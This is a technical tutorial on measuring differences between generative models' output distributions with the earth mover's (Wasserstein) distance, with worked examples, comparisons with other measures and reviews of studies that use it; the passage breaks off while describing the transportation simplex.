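# Comparing generative models with the earth mover's distance: measurement, normalisation and limits

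## What the earth mover's distance measures

The earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein-1 distance (W1), measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If one distribution is a heap of earth and the other is a hole of the same volume, the distance is the least work needed to fill the hole, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Researchers use it to measure how far the outputs of a generative model (a program that produces text, images or sound by sampling from learned probabilities) are from those of another model, an earlier version of the same model, or a body of human text.

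The earth mover's distance compares output distributions. A language model may well give two different answers to the same question, because it picks each word partly at random. For fixed prompts and sampling settings, the model's output distribution is the set of probabilities of all its possible outputs. Changing the prompt or raising the sampling temperature changes the distribution, so any comparison holds only for the prompts and settings used.

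Comparing single outputs is a poor substitute for comparing distributions. Suppose one model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. One answer from each will match in 58% of trials, which can hide the difference between the models. Two answers from the first model will differ in 18% of trials, which could be mistaken for a change in the model. Average scores can also hide differences. If everyone in one group picks 2 on a three-point scale and another group splits evenly between 1 and 3, both groups average 2.

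*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tests language models as stand-ins for people making business decisions such as order quantities and bids. It splits the gap between model and human answers into a difference in means and a difference in spread, because an intervention can shrink the average bias and still leave the model unable to reproduce how much people vary.

Agreement with individual respondents also doesn't determine how close a model's distribution of answers is to the real one. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used three models to simulate survey respondents under several prompt changes, and measured both answer-by-answer agreement and the Wasserstein distance to the real answers. Prompt changes that moved agreement the same way in every model had different effects on the distance. For one outcome,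 the combined prompt change lowered the distance by 0.129 for GPT-5.4-mini and by a negligible 0.009 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of 24 comparisons between models, 9 showed a reliable difference in how the distance changed, and 2 showed one in how agreement changed.

The earth mover's distance grew out of a problem posed in 1781 by the French mathematician Gaspard Monge, who asked how to move soil from excavations to earthworks at the least cost. He required each bit of soil to go whole to a single destination, and under that rule the problem sometimes has no solution. Around 1939, Leonid Kantorovich, working on economic planning in the Soviet Union, let a source split its load among several destinations. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) explains that this change turned the problem into a linear program, which standard methods can solve. The name "Wasserstein" comes from Leonid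 Vaseršteĭn, who used the distance in 1969. The name "earth mover's distance" comes from computer vision, where *A Metric for Distributions with Applications to Image Databases* (Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas, 1998) put it into print. *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* (Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas, 2000) credits Peleg, Werman and Rom with first proposing the idea for vision problems.

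### Transport plans and ground costs

The earth mover's distance depends on a set of points and a ground cost. The ground cost of moving one unit of mass between two points is the distance between them. For answers on a numbered scale, the obvious choice of distance is the difference between the numbers. For essays or images, somebody has to decide what the points and the ground costs are, and that decision has a large effect on the result of any real comparison.

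The second ingredient is a transport plan: a table that lists how much mass goes from each point of the first distribution to each point of the second. Call the first distribution P, with mass $p_i$ at point $x_i$, and the second Q, with mass $q_j$ at point $y_j$. A plan T has entries $T_{ij}$, none of them negative. Row i must add up to $p_i$, since all the mass at $x_i$ has to go somewhere (possibly nowhere, if it stays put), and column j must add up to $q_j$. Each plan has a total cost, and W1 is the lowest total that any plan can reach:

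$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j)$$

For continuous distributions, a joint distribution replaces the table and an average replaces the sum.

The rest of this section uses an example in which a model answers a question with 1, 2 or 3. Its output distribution is P = (0.5, 0.5, 0), meaning that it answers 1 half the time, 2 half the time and never 3. We compare P with Q = (0, 0.5, 0.5) and R = (0.5, 0, 0.5).

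For R, one plan leaves the mass at 1 in place and moves the mass at 2 to 3. The work, which is mass times distance, is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A less efficient plan moves the mass at 1 to 3 and the mass at 2 to 1, which takes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Any blend of the two plans is also valid and takes an amount of work between these values. The minimum is 0.5, so W1(P, R) = 0.5.

One plan for turning P into Q moves the half of the mass at 1 to 2 and the half at 2 to 3, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Another leaves the mass at 2 in place and moves the mass at 1 to 3, for a total of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Blends of the two plans also give 1. The distance W1(P, Q) = 1 is therefore well defined, even though the best plan isn't unique.

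The Wasserstein-2 distance, W2, averages the squared distances moved and takes the square root at the end:

$$W_2(P,Q) = \Big( \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j)^2 \Big)^{1/2}$$

Squaring the distances breaks the tie, because one long move then adds more to the total than two short moves of the same combined length. Between P and Q, the mean squared distance is 1 for the shift-by-one plan and 2 for the leapfrog plan, so W2(P, Q) = 1. Between P and R, W2 is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71.

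W2 is never smaller than W1, and it can be much larger when a few outputs move a long way. If every output moves one step, both distances are 1. If one output in a hundred moves a hundred steps and the rest stay put, W1 is still 1 but W2 is 10. An analyst who cares about rare large shifts may want that sensitivity, but it can also let a few outliers dominate the comparison.

W2 also separates cleanly into parts. Its square, as Peyré proves, equals the squared gap between the means plus the squared W2 distance that remains after both distributions have the same centre. For two bell curves on a line with means $m_1, m_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, this becomes

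$$W_2^2 = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

Suppose human order quantities average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a model's average 60 with the same standard deviation. W2 is then 10. A new prompt lowers the model's mean to 50, which removes the average bias, but it also reduces the standard deviation to 2, so W2 falls only to 8.

### The one-dimensional formula

When the points lie on a line there is no need to search through plans. Write $F_P(x)$ for the cumulative share of P at or below x, and $F_Q(x)$ likewise. Then W1 is the area between the two cumulative curves:

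$$W_1(P,Q) = \int |F_P(x) - F_Q(x)|\, dx$$

On a line, the earth mover's distance between P and Q equals the area between their cumulative distribution curves. If P has 0.5 more mass than Q to the left of some point, every plan must move at least 0.5 across that point. The work (mass times distance) done over a short stretch of line is therefore at least this difference in mass times the length of the stretch. Adding these minimums over the whole line gives the area between the curves, so no plan can take less work than that. A plan that preserves order, moving the lowest mass to the lowest place and so on up, achieves this minimum.

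Answers 1, 2 and 3 have two stretches between them, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The cumulative shares at 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 1 for P, 0 and 0.5 for Q, and 0.5 and 0.5 for R. The gaps between P and Q are therefore 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1. The gaps between P and R are 0 and 0.5, which sum to 0.5. Both sums match the results from the plans above.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to human and model answers on ten-point survey questions, with a sum over nine gaps. It uses W1 because the answers are ordered, and a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count for less than a shift to "strongly disagree".

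Slicing the area horizontally gives the same result. This means matching the two distributions percentile by percentile (median to median, 90th percentile to 90th percentile) and averaging the absolute gaps. Averaging the squared gaps instead and taking the square root gives W2. Neither shortcut works in several dimensions, where "lowest mass first" has no meaning.

### The dual form

W1 has a second definition that makes no mention of moving anything. Take a function f that assigns a score to every point, with the one restriction that its slope is at most 1: the scores of two points never differ by more than the ground cost between them. Work out the mean score under P and under Q. W1 is the largest gap between those means that any such function can show:

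$$W_1(P,Q) = \max_{f\,:\,|f(x)-f(y)|\,\le\, d(x,y)} \big( \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f] \big)$$

Given any transport plan, the gap in mean score is the sum over all shipments of the mass shipped times the change in score along the way. The change in score is never more than the distance travelled, so the gap can't exceed the plan's total of mass times distance. Every admissible function therefore gives a lower bound on W1, and every plan gives an upper bound. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which is harder to prove, states that the largest lower bound equals the smallest upper bound.

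This gives a way to confirm that a plan is optimal without checking the others. For P and R, the function f(x) = x is admissible because its slope is 1. The mean of P is 1.5 and the mean of R is 2, a difference of 0.5. The sign doesn't matter, since −f is also admissible. We already have a plan that gives a total of 0.5, so that plan and f are both optimal.

The difference between two means is therefore never larger than W1. For P and R it equals W1, because going from P to R moves mass only upward. In the earlier example, where one group all picked 2 and the other split between 1 and 3, the means are equal, so f(x) = x shows no gap. The function |x − 2| averages 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. That gap of 1 equals W1, since everybody has to move one step.

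*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses the dual form to train image generators. Its method trains a second neural network, called the critic, to approximate f, and adjusts the generator to reduce the gap the critic finds.

### Metric properties and units

W1 behaves like an ordinary distance if the ground cost does. It is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but this depends on what the points represent. If they record only the length of each answer, two models whose answers have the same distribution of lengths are at distance zero, even if the content differs.

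The last property can be proved by chaining a plan from P to R with a plan from R to Q. Mass that the first plan delivers to a point leaves it in the proportions that the second plan prescribes. The result is a valid plan from P to Q, and its cost is at most the sum of the two plans' costs. In the running example, W1(P, R) and W1(R, Q) are both 0.5 and W1(P, Q) is 1, so the direct distance equals the sum.

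If two versions of a model are each 0.3 from the same human corpus, the triangle inequality allows them to be identical or as much as 0.6 apart. Equal distance from a reference is therefore not evidence that two models are similar.

W1 and W2 are both in the units of the ground cost. In the example these are steps on the answer scale, so W1(P, R) = 0.5 means that answers have to move half a step on average. If the scores are response lengths in words, W1 is also in words, and recording the lengths in hundreds of words divides it by 100. Judging whether a W1 of 0.5 is large or small therefore requires knowing the unit. On a bounded scale, the distance can also be compared with its maximum, the full width of the scale, which it reaches when one distribution lies entirely at the bottom and the other entirely at the top.

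### Other measures, and distributions that do not overlap

Three other measures turn up constantly beside W1.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a list of outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Some authors, including Peyré, leave out the half, which doubles every value. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) uses total variation to compare how often language models produce each of a fixed set of outcomes.

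The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q, averaged over outcomes drawn from P. Its value generally changes if P and Q are swapped, and it is infinite if P can produce something that Q cannot. Training a model by maximum likelihood on a very large dataset in effect minimises this divergence.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is computed from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. Its square is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between P and Q. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) plots the MMD between models from different developers' families against their release dates to see whether the models are converging.

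Here is the running example under each measure. The MMD uses a Gaussian kernel, a common choice, with a width of one answer step.

| Measure | P against Q | P against R |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| W2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Total variation is 0.5 in both cases because half the probability is in the wrong place, and the formula doesn't depend on how far away the right place is. Total variation is itself an earth mover's distance, one in which any two different points are a distance of 1 apart.

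The earth mover's distance (W1) differs most from other measures when two distributions have no outcome in common. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) puts all of one distribution at 0 and all of the other at 10. W1 is then 10, while total variation is 1 and would still be 1 if the second point were at 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for any separation, as *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) points out for the same kind of example, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks smoothly to zero as the points approach each other. MMD varies with distance, but only at short range. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, it is 0.89 for points one unit apart and 1.41 at both five and ten units, because the kernel is nearly zero for points more than a few widths apart.

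Arjovsky and colleagues give a two-dimensional version. One distribution is uniform along a vertical line segment, and the other is the same segment moved sideways by θ. For any nonzero θ, total variation is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Both are 0 when the segments coincide. W1 is |θ|. They were concerned with training, where a measure that stays flat provides no gradient for adjusting the generator.

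Lack of overlap is, if anything, a bigger problem for measurement, because it is normal with free text. Long responses hardly ever repeat. If we collect a thousand from each of two models and turn each response into a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, probably no point will occur in both samples. Total variation between the samples is then 1, however similar the models are. W1 still depends on how close the points lie, although with finite samples it is above zero even for two batches from the same model.

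This tolerance makes W1 unreliable for detecting all new behaviour, however rare. Suppose a new version of a model, once in a thousand responses, writes something the old version never would. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from new to old is infinite, but W1 is only a thousandth of the distance between the new response and whatever it replaced, which could easily go unnoticed.

On ordered scales, the choice between W1 and total variation may matter less than the table suggests. Only the misplaced share of the mass has to move, and none of it has to move further than the width of the scale, so W1 divided by that width cannot exceed total variation. In the example, this normalised W1 is 0.5 in one case and 0.25 in the other, while total variation is 0.5 in both. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared methods for eliciting answer distributions from six language models, scoring them first with total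 variation and then with normalised W1. All the scores rose, as the bound implies, and on average over three datasets the same method scored best for all six models. If the options have no order, as with the names of political parties, the only neutral ground cost is the same for every pair of different options, which makes normalised W1 equal to total variation.

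## Turning model outputs into points with a cost between them

To compare written answers with W1, an analyst needs a representation, which is a rule that turns each output into a number or a list of numbers. The choice of representation and ground cost can determine the result. For example, a ground cost based on shared words puts "take 5 mg twice a day" and "take 50 mg twice a day" close together, and "two daily doses of 5 mg" further away. If the representation keeps only the size of the dose, the first and third coincide and the second is far away.

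A difference between outputs adds to W1 only if the representation keeps it, and then only as much as the ground cost assigns to it. Collecting more samples does not recover a difference that the representation discards.

### Scores and survey answers

The easiest representation to work with is a single number per response, such as a toxicity score from a classifier, a length in words, or 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. The one-dimensional formula then applies, and the result has a unit that is easy to interpret. Everything else about the response is lost. If one model insults women in 5% of its responses, another insults men in 5%, and the classifier scores the insults alike, W1 on toxicity scores is 0. The classifier's errors also affect the distance, so a model that switches to a dialect the classifier wrongly scores as toxic will seem to have become more toxic.

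Some single-number representations are computed from richer ones. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) turns repeated responses to the same prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a neural network trained to put similar texts close together. It then compares distributions of distances using the one-dimensional Wasserstein formula. Distances among the responses to one prompt measure how scattered the responses are, but not where they lie. For example, the responses are equally close together whether a model always gives the right answer or always gives the same wrong one.

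Survey answers often have an order, and numbering them can preserve it. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine language models with US poll respondents on 1,498 questions, numbering each question's options 1, 2, 3 and so on. They rejected total variation because it ignores how far apart two answers are.

Some options have no obvious place on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues left out "Refused" and compared refusal rates separately. Without the second comparison, a model that refuses 90% of the time could be at distance 0 from one that never refuses, if their remaining answers had the same proportions. When the last option was a hedge such as "About the same", they placed it at the mean of the other codes, so "better", "worse" and "about the same" get the codes 1, 2 and 1.5. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would have put "about the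 same" further from "better" than "worse" is.

Even when "neither agree nor disagree" is printed in the middle of a scale, it may not belong there. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* cites an earlier survey study in which most people who chose this option had no opinion. In its own data, 26% of respondents chose it when asked whether vaccines are safe, while the three models chose it for 0%, 1% and 5% of the same people. Integer codes put a person with no opinion one step from "agree", the same distance as from "agree" to "strongly agree". Whether that is the right cost depends on what respondents meant by the neutral answer, which the data can't show.

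The spacing between answer options is also a choice. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which tests language models' cultural awareness across time, multiplies each difference in cumulative share by the distance to the next option, so the options don't have to be evenly spaced. Suppose a question about how often people do something offers "never", "monthly" and "daily". Model A matches the human answers except that 30% of the mass has moved from "never" to "monthly". Model B matches them except that 20% has moved from "monthly" to "daily". With positions 1, 2 and 3, A's distance from the human answers is 0.3 and B's is 0.2, so B is closer. With positions in times per year (0, 12 and 365), A's distance is 3.6 and B's is 70.6, so A is closer. Dividing by the width of the scale, as is common with survey answers, would not change either ranking.

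The answers to many survey questions have no usable order. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) found that only about 40% of the answer sets in Santurkar and colleagues' data form an ordered scale. They warn that W1 may impose an artificial structure on the rest, so they also report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order and is a symmetric, always finite relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

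They also put 158 gender-related questions to three small open models in several answer formats. Mistral-7B was closest to the human answers with multiple-choice and free-text questions and furthest from them with agreement scales, while Gemma-3-12B showed the reverse. The agreement scales did not directly produce a distribution to compare with the human one, so Merzlyakova and colleagues averaged the model's agreement with each option and rescaled the averages to add up to 1. They attribute part of the reversal in the ranking to this step.

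### Counts and embeddings of whole responses

Counting features preserves more information about a free-text response than a single score does. The features can be individual words, or properties such as sentence length and pronoun use; one established set has 67 linguistic features. Each response becomes a row of numbers, and an analyst can trace a large distance back to particular columns. Columns with large numbers dominate the distance unless the analyst rescales them. Word counts lose word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" become the same point.

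The distance between two models under a coarse representation can be a lower bound on their distance under a finer one. For example, a response's length is the sum of its word counts, so the lengths of two responses differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their word counts. If the ground cost is that sum of absolute differences, W1 between two models' word-count distributions is at least W1 between their length distributions. A difference in length distributions therefore implies a difference in word-count distributions, which can also differ when the lengths match.

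Embeddings of whole responses can place a paraphrase near the original even when the two share no words. But their dimensions have no labels, and what they preserve depends on how the encoder was trained. In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) probed clusters of text embeddings and found that the clusters encode syntax and coherence but ignore surface features. This is useful for judging the quality of generated text, but less useful for detecting changes in formatting or punctuation.

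Embeddings can also miss negation, which is more worrying. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98. If the analyst scales the embeddings to unit length, the straight-line distance is 0.28 for the harmless rewording and 0.20 for the negation, which reverses the meaning.

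*Sentence Smith* (2025) found the weakness across a range of embedding models. Replacing a word with its antonym or negating a statement often caused errors, while replacing a word with a more general one accounted for only about 9% of them. A high score on a general benchmark did little to guarantee a good result on these tests, where the best small model on one such benchmark came 20th. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improved an encoder's handling of negation by further training it on synthetic examples, without much loss on general benchmarks. An analyst who cares mainly about whether a model agrees or refuses may still do better to label each output as one or the other.

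### Euclidean and cosine costs

Embedding the outputs does not determine which distance to use between them. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *nSimplex Zen* (2023) points out that "cosine distance" is ambiguous. It can mean 1 minus the cosine similarity, the angle itself, or the straight-line distance after scaling both vectors to unit length.

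All three put pairs of vectors in the same order from nearest to furthest. On unit-length vectors, cosine and Euclidean distance therefore give identical nearest neighbours, as *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes. The choice still affects transport, because the total cost of a transport plan is a sum of individual costs, and their order alone doesn't determine that sum.

Suppose half of one model's responses lie at 0° and half at 45° on a circle of radius 1, while half of a second model's responses lie at 45° and half at 90°. One transport plan moves all the mass by 45°, and another leaves the mass at 45° in place and moves the rest by 90°.

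| Ground cost | Everything moves 45° | Half moves 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus cosine similarity | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Angle in radians | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The best plan is the first under one cost and the second under another, and with angles the two plans tie. The cause is a short identity. For vectors u and v of length 1,

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2\,(1-\cos(u,v))$$

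so 1 minus cosine similarity is half the squared straight-line distance. Transport under that cost gives half of the squared W2 distance between the unit-length vectors, and not their W1. *Forest-Guided Semantic Transport for Label-Supervised Manifold Alignment* (2026) makes use of the identity to run a solver built for Euclidean distances while keeping the geometry of cosine similarity.

The first of the three costs isn't a true distance, as *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) also notes. It is 1 between vectors 90° apart but only 0.29 between vectors 45° apart, so two 45° steps add up to less than one 90° step. This violates the triangle inequality, so the guarantees for W1 that depend on it no longer hold. Scaling the vectors to unit length and then using straight-line distance avoids the problem.

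Scaling to unit length also discards the lengths of the vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart before scaling and coincide afterwards. Whether this matters depends on the encoder. If the encoder averages the word vectors in a response, the result's length carries some information, because vectors that point in different directions have a short average. Unit-length vectors are never more than 2 apart, whereas unscaled distances have no fixed maximum, so raw values from the two set-ups aren't comparable. Papers don't always report which they used.

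### Word mover's distance and the effect of dimension

The word mover's distance is W1 between two documents, each treated as a distribution over words. Each word's share of the text is its mass, and the distance between word embeddings is the ground cost. Kusner and colleagues introduced it in 2015 and reported that it classified documents far better than plain word counts. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2022), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, traced most of that advantage to an unequal comparison.

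The original evaluation of word mover's distance converted each document's word counts to shares of the total for the new method, but used raw counts for the word-count method it was compared with. A 100-word document and a 1,000-word document that use the same words in the same proportions are then far apart by word counts but at distance 0 by word mover's distance. Sato and colleagues divided each document's counts by their total, a step called L1 normalisation, and added up the absolute differences in share. They proved that this sum is a transport distance in which moving between any two different words costs 2. The remaining performance gap between the methods therefore measures what the embeddings contribute.

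They tested this on eight document collections. A classifier gave each document the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and they averaged each method's errors relative to those of normalised word counts. Some methods used TF-IDF weighting, which gives more weight to words that occur in few documents.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Raw word counts, summed absolute differences | 3.93 |
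| Normalised word counts | 1.00 |
| Word mover's distance | 0.92 |
| Normalised word counts with TF-IDF | 0.86 |
| Word mover's distance with TF-IDF | 0.80 |

Normalisation cut the error by a factor of 3.9, and the embeddings cut it by a further factor of 1.09. The original paper had claimed an improvement of about 60%. The collections also contained many duplicate documents, and once Sato and colleagues removed them, the gain from the embeddings fell to about 5%, or 2% with TF-IDF. They consider this remaining gain real, but it requires much more computation. They found that the original code scaled the word embeddings to unit length, which the paper did not mention.

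The embeddings add so little because they have so many dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 300 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.06, so nearly all pairs of random unit vectors are close to $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, apart. With 5 dimensions, it is 0.45, and the distances vary widely. Word embeddings show the same tendency, although they aren't random. When Sato and colleagues plotted how far the optimal plans moved each word, they found one peak at exactly 0, for words that occur in both documents, and another around 1, for all other words.

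When every move between different words has the same cost, W1 measures only word overlap, and the word mover's distance comes close to this in practice. With 300-dimensional embeddings, its correlation with the distance between normalised word counts ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 across the eight collections. After the researchers compressed the embeddings to 5 dimensions, the correlation fell to between 0.30 and 0.61, but compression discarded so much information that the error rose to 1.77 on the same relative scale.

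In one of their examples, "Obama" is 1.17 from "President" and 1.34 from "band", a small difference given how much more closely "Obama" is related to "President". "Greets" is 0.98 from "speaks". The distance from "Obama greets" to "President speaks" is therefore (1.17 + 0.98)/2, or about 1.08. The distance to "band greets" is only 1.34/2 = 0.67, even though its meaning is less similar, because the shared word "greets" adds nothing to the total.

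Sato and colleagues studied older word embeddings, and encoders for whole responses may spread their points better. If they don't, W1 will be less informative than a measure of word overlap. Two long responses are almost never identical, so the ground costs no longer have a peak at 0, and W1 comes out near the same value for any two models. A histogram of the ground costs between responses is a quick check for this.

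### Pooled and per-prompt comparison

An analyst with responses to many prompts can pool each model's responses into one distribution, or compute a distance for each prompt and average the results. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request and answers every benign one, and another does the reverse. The test has equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, and each refusal is represented as 1 and each answer as 0.

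| | Harmful requests | Benign requests | All requests pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's refusal rate | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Second model's refusal rate | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| W1 between the models | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pooled distance is 0 and the mean per-prompt distance is 1, the largest value possible. Pooling discards the link between a response and its prompt, so a plan can match the first model's refusal to build a bomb with the second model's refusal to bake a cake. Separate plans for each prompt combine into a valid plan for the pool, so pooled W1 cannot exceed the mean per-prompt W1. A large pooled distance therefore guarantees that the models differ on at least some prompts, but they can differ on every prompt even when the pooled distance is small.

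The pooled distance also depends on the mix of prompts. With nine benign requests for every harmful one, the first model refuses 10% of requests and the second refuses 90%, so the pooled distance is 0.8, while the mean per-prompt distance is still 1.

One compromise is to make the prompt part of the point and add a cost λ for moving mass between the harmful and benign groups. In the example with equal numbers, W1 is then the smaller of λ and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives the pooled result, and any λ of at least 1 gives the per-prompt result.

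Survey simulations show that comparing pooled answers can give a much smaller distance than comparing answers person by person. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, each simulated person has one predicted and one real answer, so W1 for that person is the absolute error. On a three-point question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the distance between Gemini 3 Flash's pooled answers and the real ones was 0.18, while its mean error per person was 0.52. A formal prompt moved the two measures in opposite directions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, lowering its mean error per person by 0.044 and raising its pooled distance by 0.038. Both changes narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple testing, although the rise in pooled distance was significant when averaged over three versions of the prompt.

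Averaging over prompts ignores how answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose half of a population says yes to two policies and the other half says no to both. In a simulated population, everyone supports exactly one of the policies, with half supporting each. Each question has a 50–50 split in both populations, so the mean per-question distance is 0. If each point is instead a person's pair of answers and the cost is the number of answers changed, W1 is 1.

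Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They compared a language model prompted to adopt demographic personas with one fine-tuned on text by members of the same groups. The fine-tuned model came closer to the human answers on individual questions. The prompted model reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better, though neither model reproduced them well.

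Estimating W1 for each prompt requires many responses per prompt, which takes a lot of compute. With one response per model, we can only measure the distance between those two responses. That distance includes each model's randomness, so it is usually above zero even for identical models.

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, avoid this randomness by generating no text. They record the log-probability that each of 552 models assigns to each response in a fixed set of prompt-response pairs, then subtract each model's average. The squared distance between two models' lists, divided by twice the number of pairs, approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over prompts. The approximation assumes that the models are close to the distribution that produced the responses. The method needs access to the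 models' probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it has no ground cost, so a paraphrase counts as a different response.

### A map of 32 models

*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* compares models both with and without matching their prompts. The study gave 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks to 32 models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and collected one response per prompt from each model. It passed up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of each response through an encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which produced a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. The study averaged these vectors to get one vector per response and did not scale the result to unit length.

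The simplest of its three dissimilarities is the mean per-prompt distance, which is the Euclidean distance between two models' responses to the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. Another uses each pair's full list of 10,000 distances, one per prompt. Principal component analysis finds the direction, a weighting of the prompts, along which these lists vary most, and each pair's score is its position along that direction.

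The third is the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, which compares only the distances within each model's own set of responses. Let $C_{ab}$ be the distance between responses a and b of the first model, and $C'_{cd}$ the distance between responses c and d of the second. A transport plan T matches responses across the models, and the discrepancy is

$$\min_T \sum_{a,b,c,d} (C_{ab} - C'_{cd})^2\, T_{ac}\, T_{bd}$$

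The Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy is small if the plan can send pairs that are close together in one model to pairs that are equally close in the other. It uses no costs between responses of different models, so the two sets could even come from different encoders. *Towards Optimal Transport with Global Invariances* (2018) shows that, with cosine similarities and squared differences, the problem is equivalent to ordinary transport with the added freedom to transform one whole space. This freedom can hide differences between models. For example, a model that always replies "yes" and one that always replies "no" have a discrepancy of 0, because within each model all responses are identical. The 32-model study used 1 minus cosine similarity for the internal distances and, to save computing time, only 256 of the prompts.

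| Dissimilarity | Models whose nearest neighbour is in the same family | Rank correlation with mean per-prompt distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per-prompt distance | 21 of 32 | 1.00 |
| Principal component score | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

Choosing neighbours at random would give about 5 of 32, so family resemblance shows up in all three. It is weakest for Gromov–Wasserstein, which paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with Qwen3.7-Max and a Claude Opus model with GPT-5.2. The study also built a tree by repeatedly merging the groups with the smallest average distance between them. GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-72B stood apart from the other models, and several of the remaining clusters mixed recent models from different developers. The mean per-prompt distance was 6.8 for the closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, while GPT-2 averaged 88.5 from the other models. The distances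 are therefore not all close to one value, although differences in vector length may account for some of the spread.

Newer models tended to be closer to other families, with a correlation of −0.52 between release date and average distance. GPT-2, which is both the oldest model and the furthest outlier, accounts for some of this correlation.

As a check, the study replaced each averaged vector with the full set of token embeddings and computed the squared MMD between two models' responses to each prompt. The average over prompts had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the mean per-prompt distance, and 28 of the 32 models kept the same nearest neighbour. This is good evidence that averaging the tokens had little effect on the ranking, but weaker evidence for the map as a whole, because the check used the same encoder and the same single response per prompt.

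The study tested the choice of encoder separately by repeating the mean per-prompt analysis with three others, one of them 73 times smaller. Their rank correlations with the original were 0.92 to 0.93, the two outliers were the same, and the trend over time remained. The three replacements correlated with one another at 0.99, so the original encoder differed most from the others. Each encoder has its own scale, so only the ordering of distances can be compared between encoders, not a particular value such as 6.8.

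## Computing the distance or a cheaper substitute

If an analyst collects 5,000 responses from each of two models and turns them into points, the table of ground costs between the two sets has 25 million entries. A computer can find the best transport plan over that table, but the work grows quickly with the number of responses, so many researchers use a faster substitute. Papers call several of these substitutes "EMD" or "Wasserstein distance", although their values are not interchangeable. For one pair of models below, the same data give 0, 0.37, 0.72 or 1, depending on the method.

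### Exact transport by linear programming

The total cost of a plan and the constraints on its row and column sums are linear in the plan's entries, so finding W1 is a linear program. Peyré describes the classical method, the transportation simplex, which starts from a valid plan and improves it one loop at a time.

The algorithm keeps a set of routes that connects all the sources and destinations without forming a loop. Adding one more route creates exactly one loop. The algorithm can then alternately increase and decrease the mass on successive routes around the loop, starting with an increase on the new route, without changing any row or column sum. If this lowers the total cost, the algorithm shifts mass until a route in the loop is empty, then removes that route. The plan is optimal when no new route would lower the cost.

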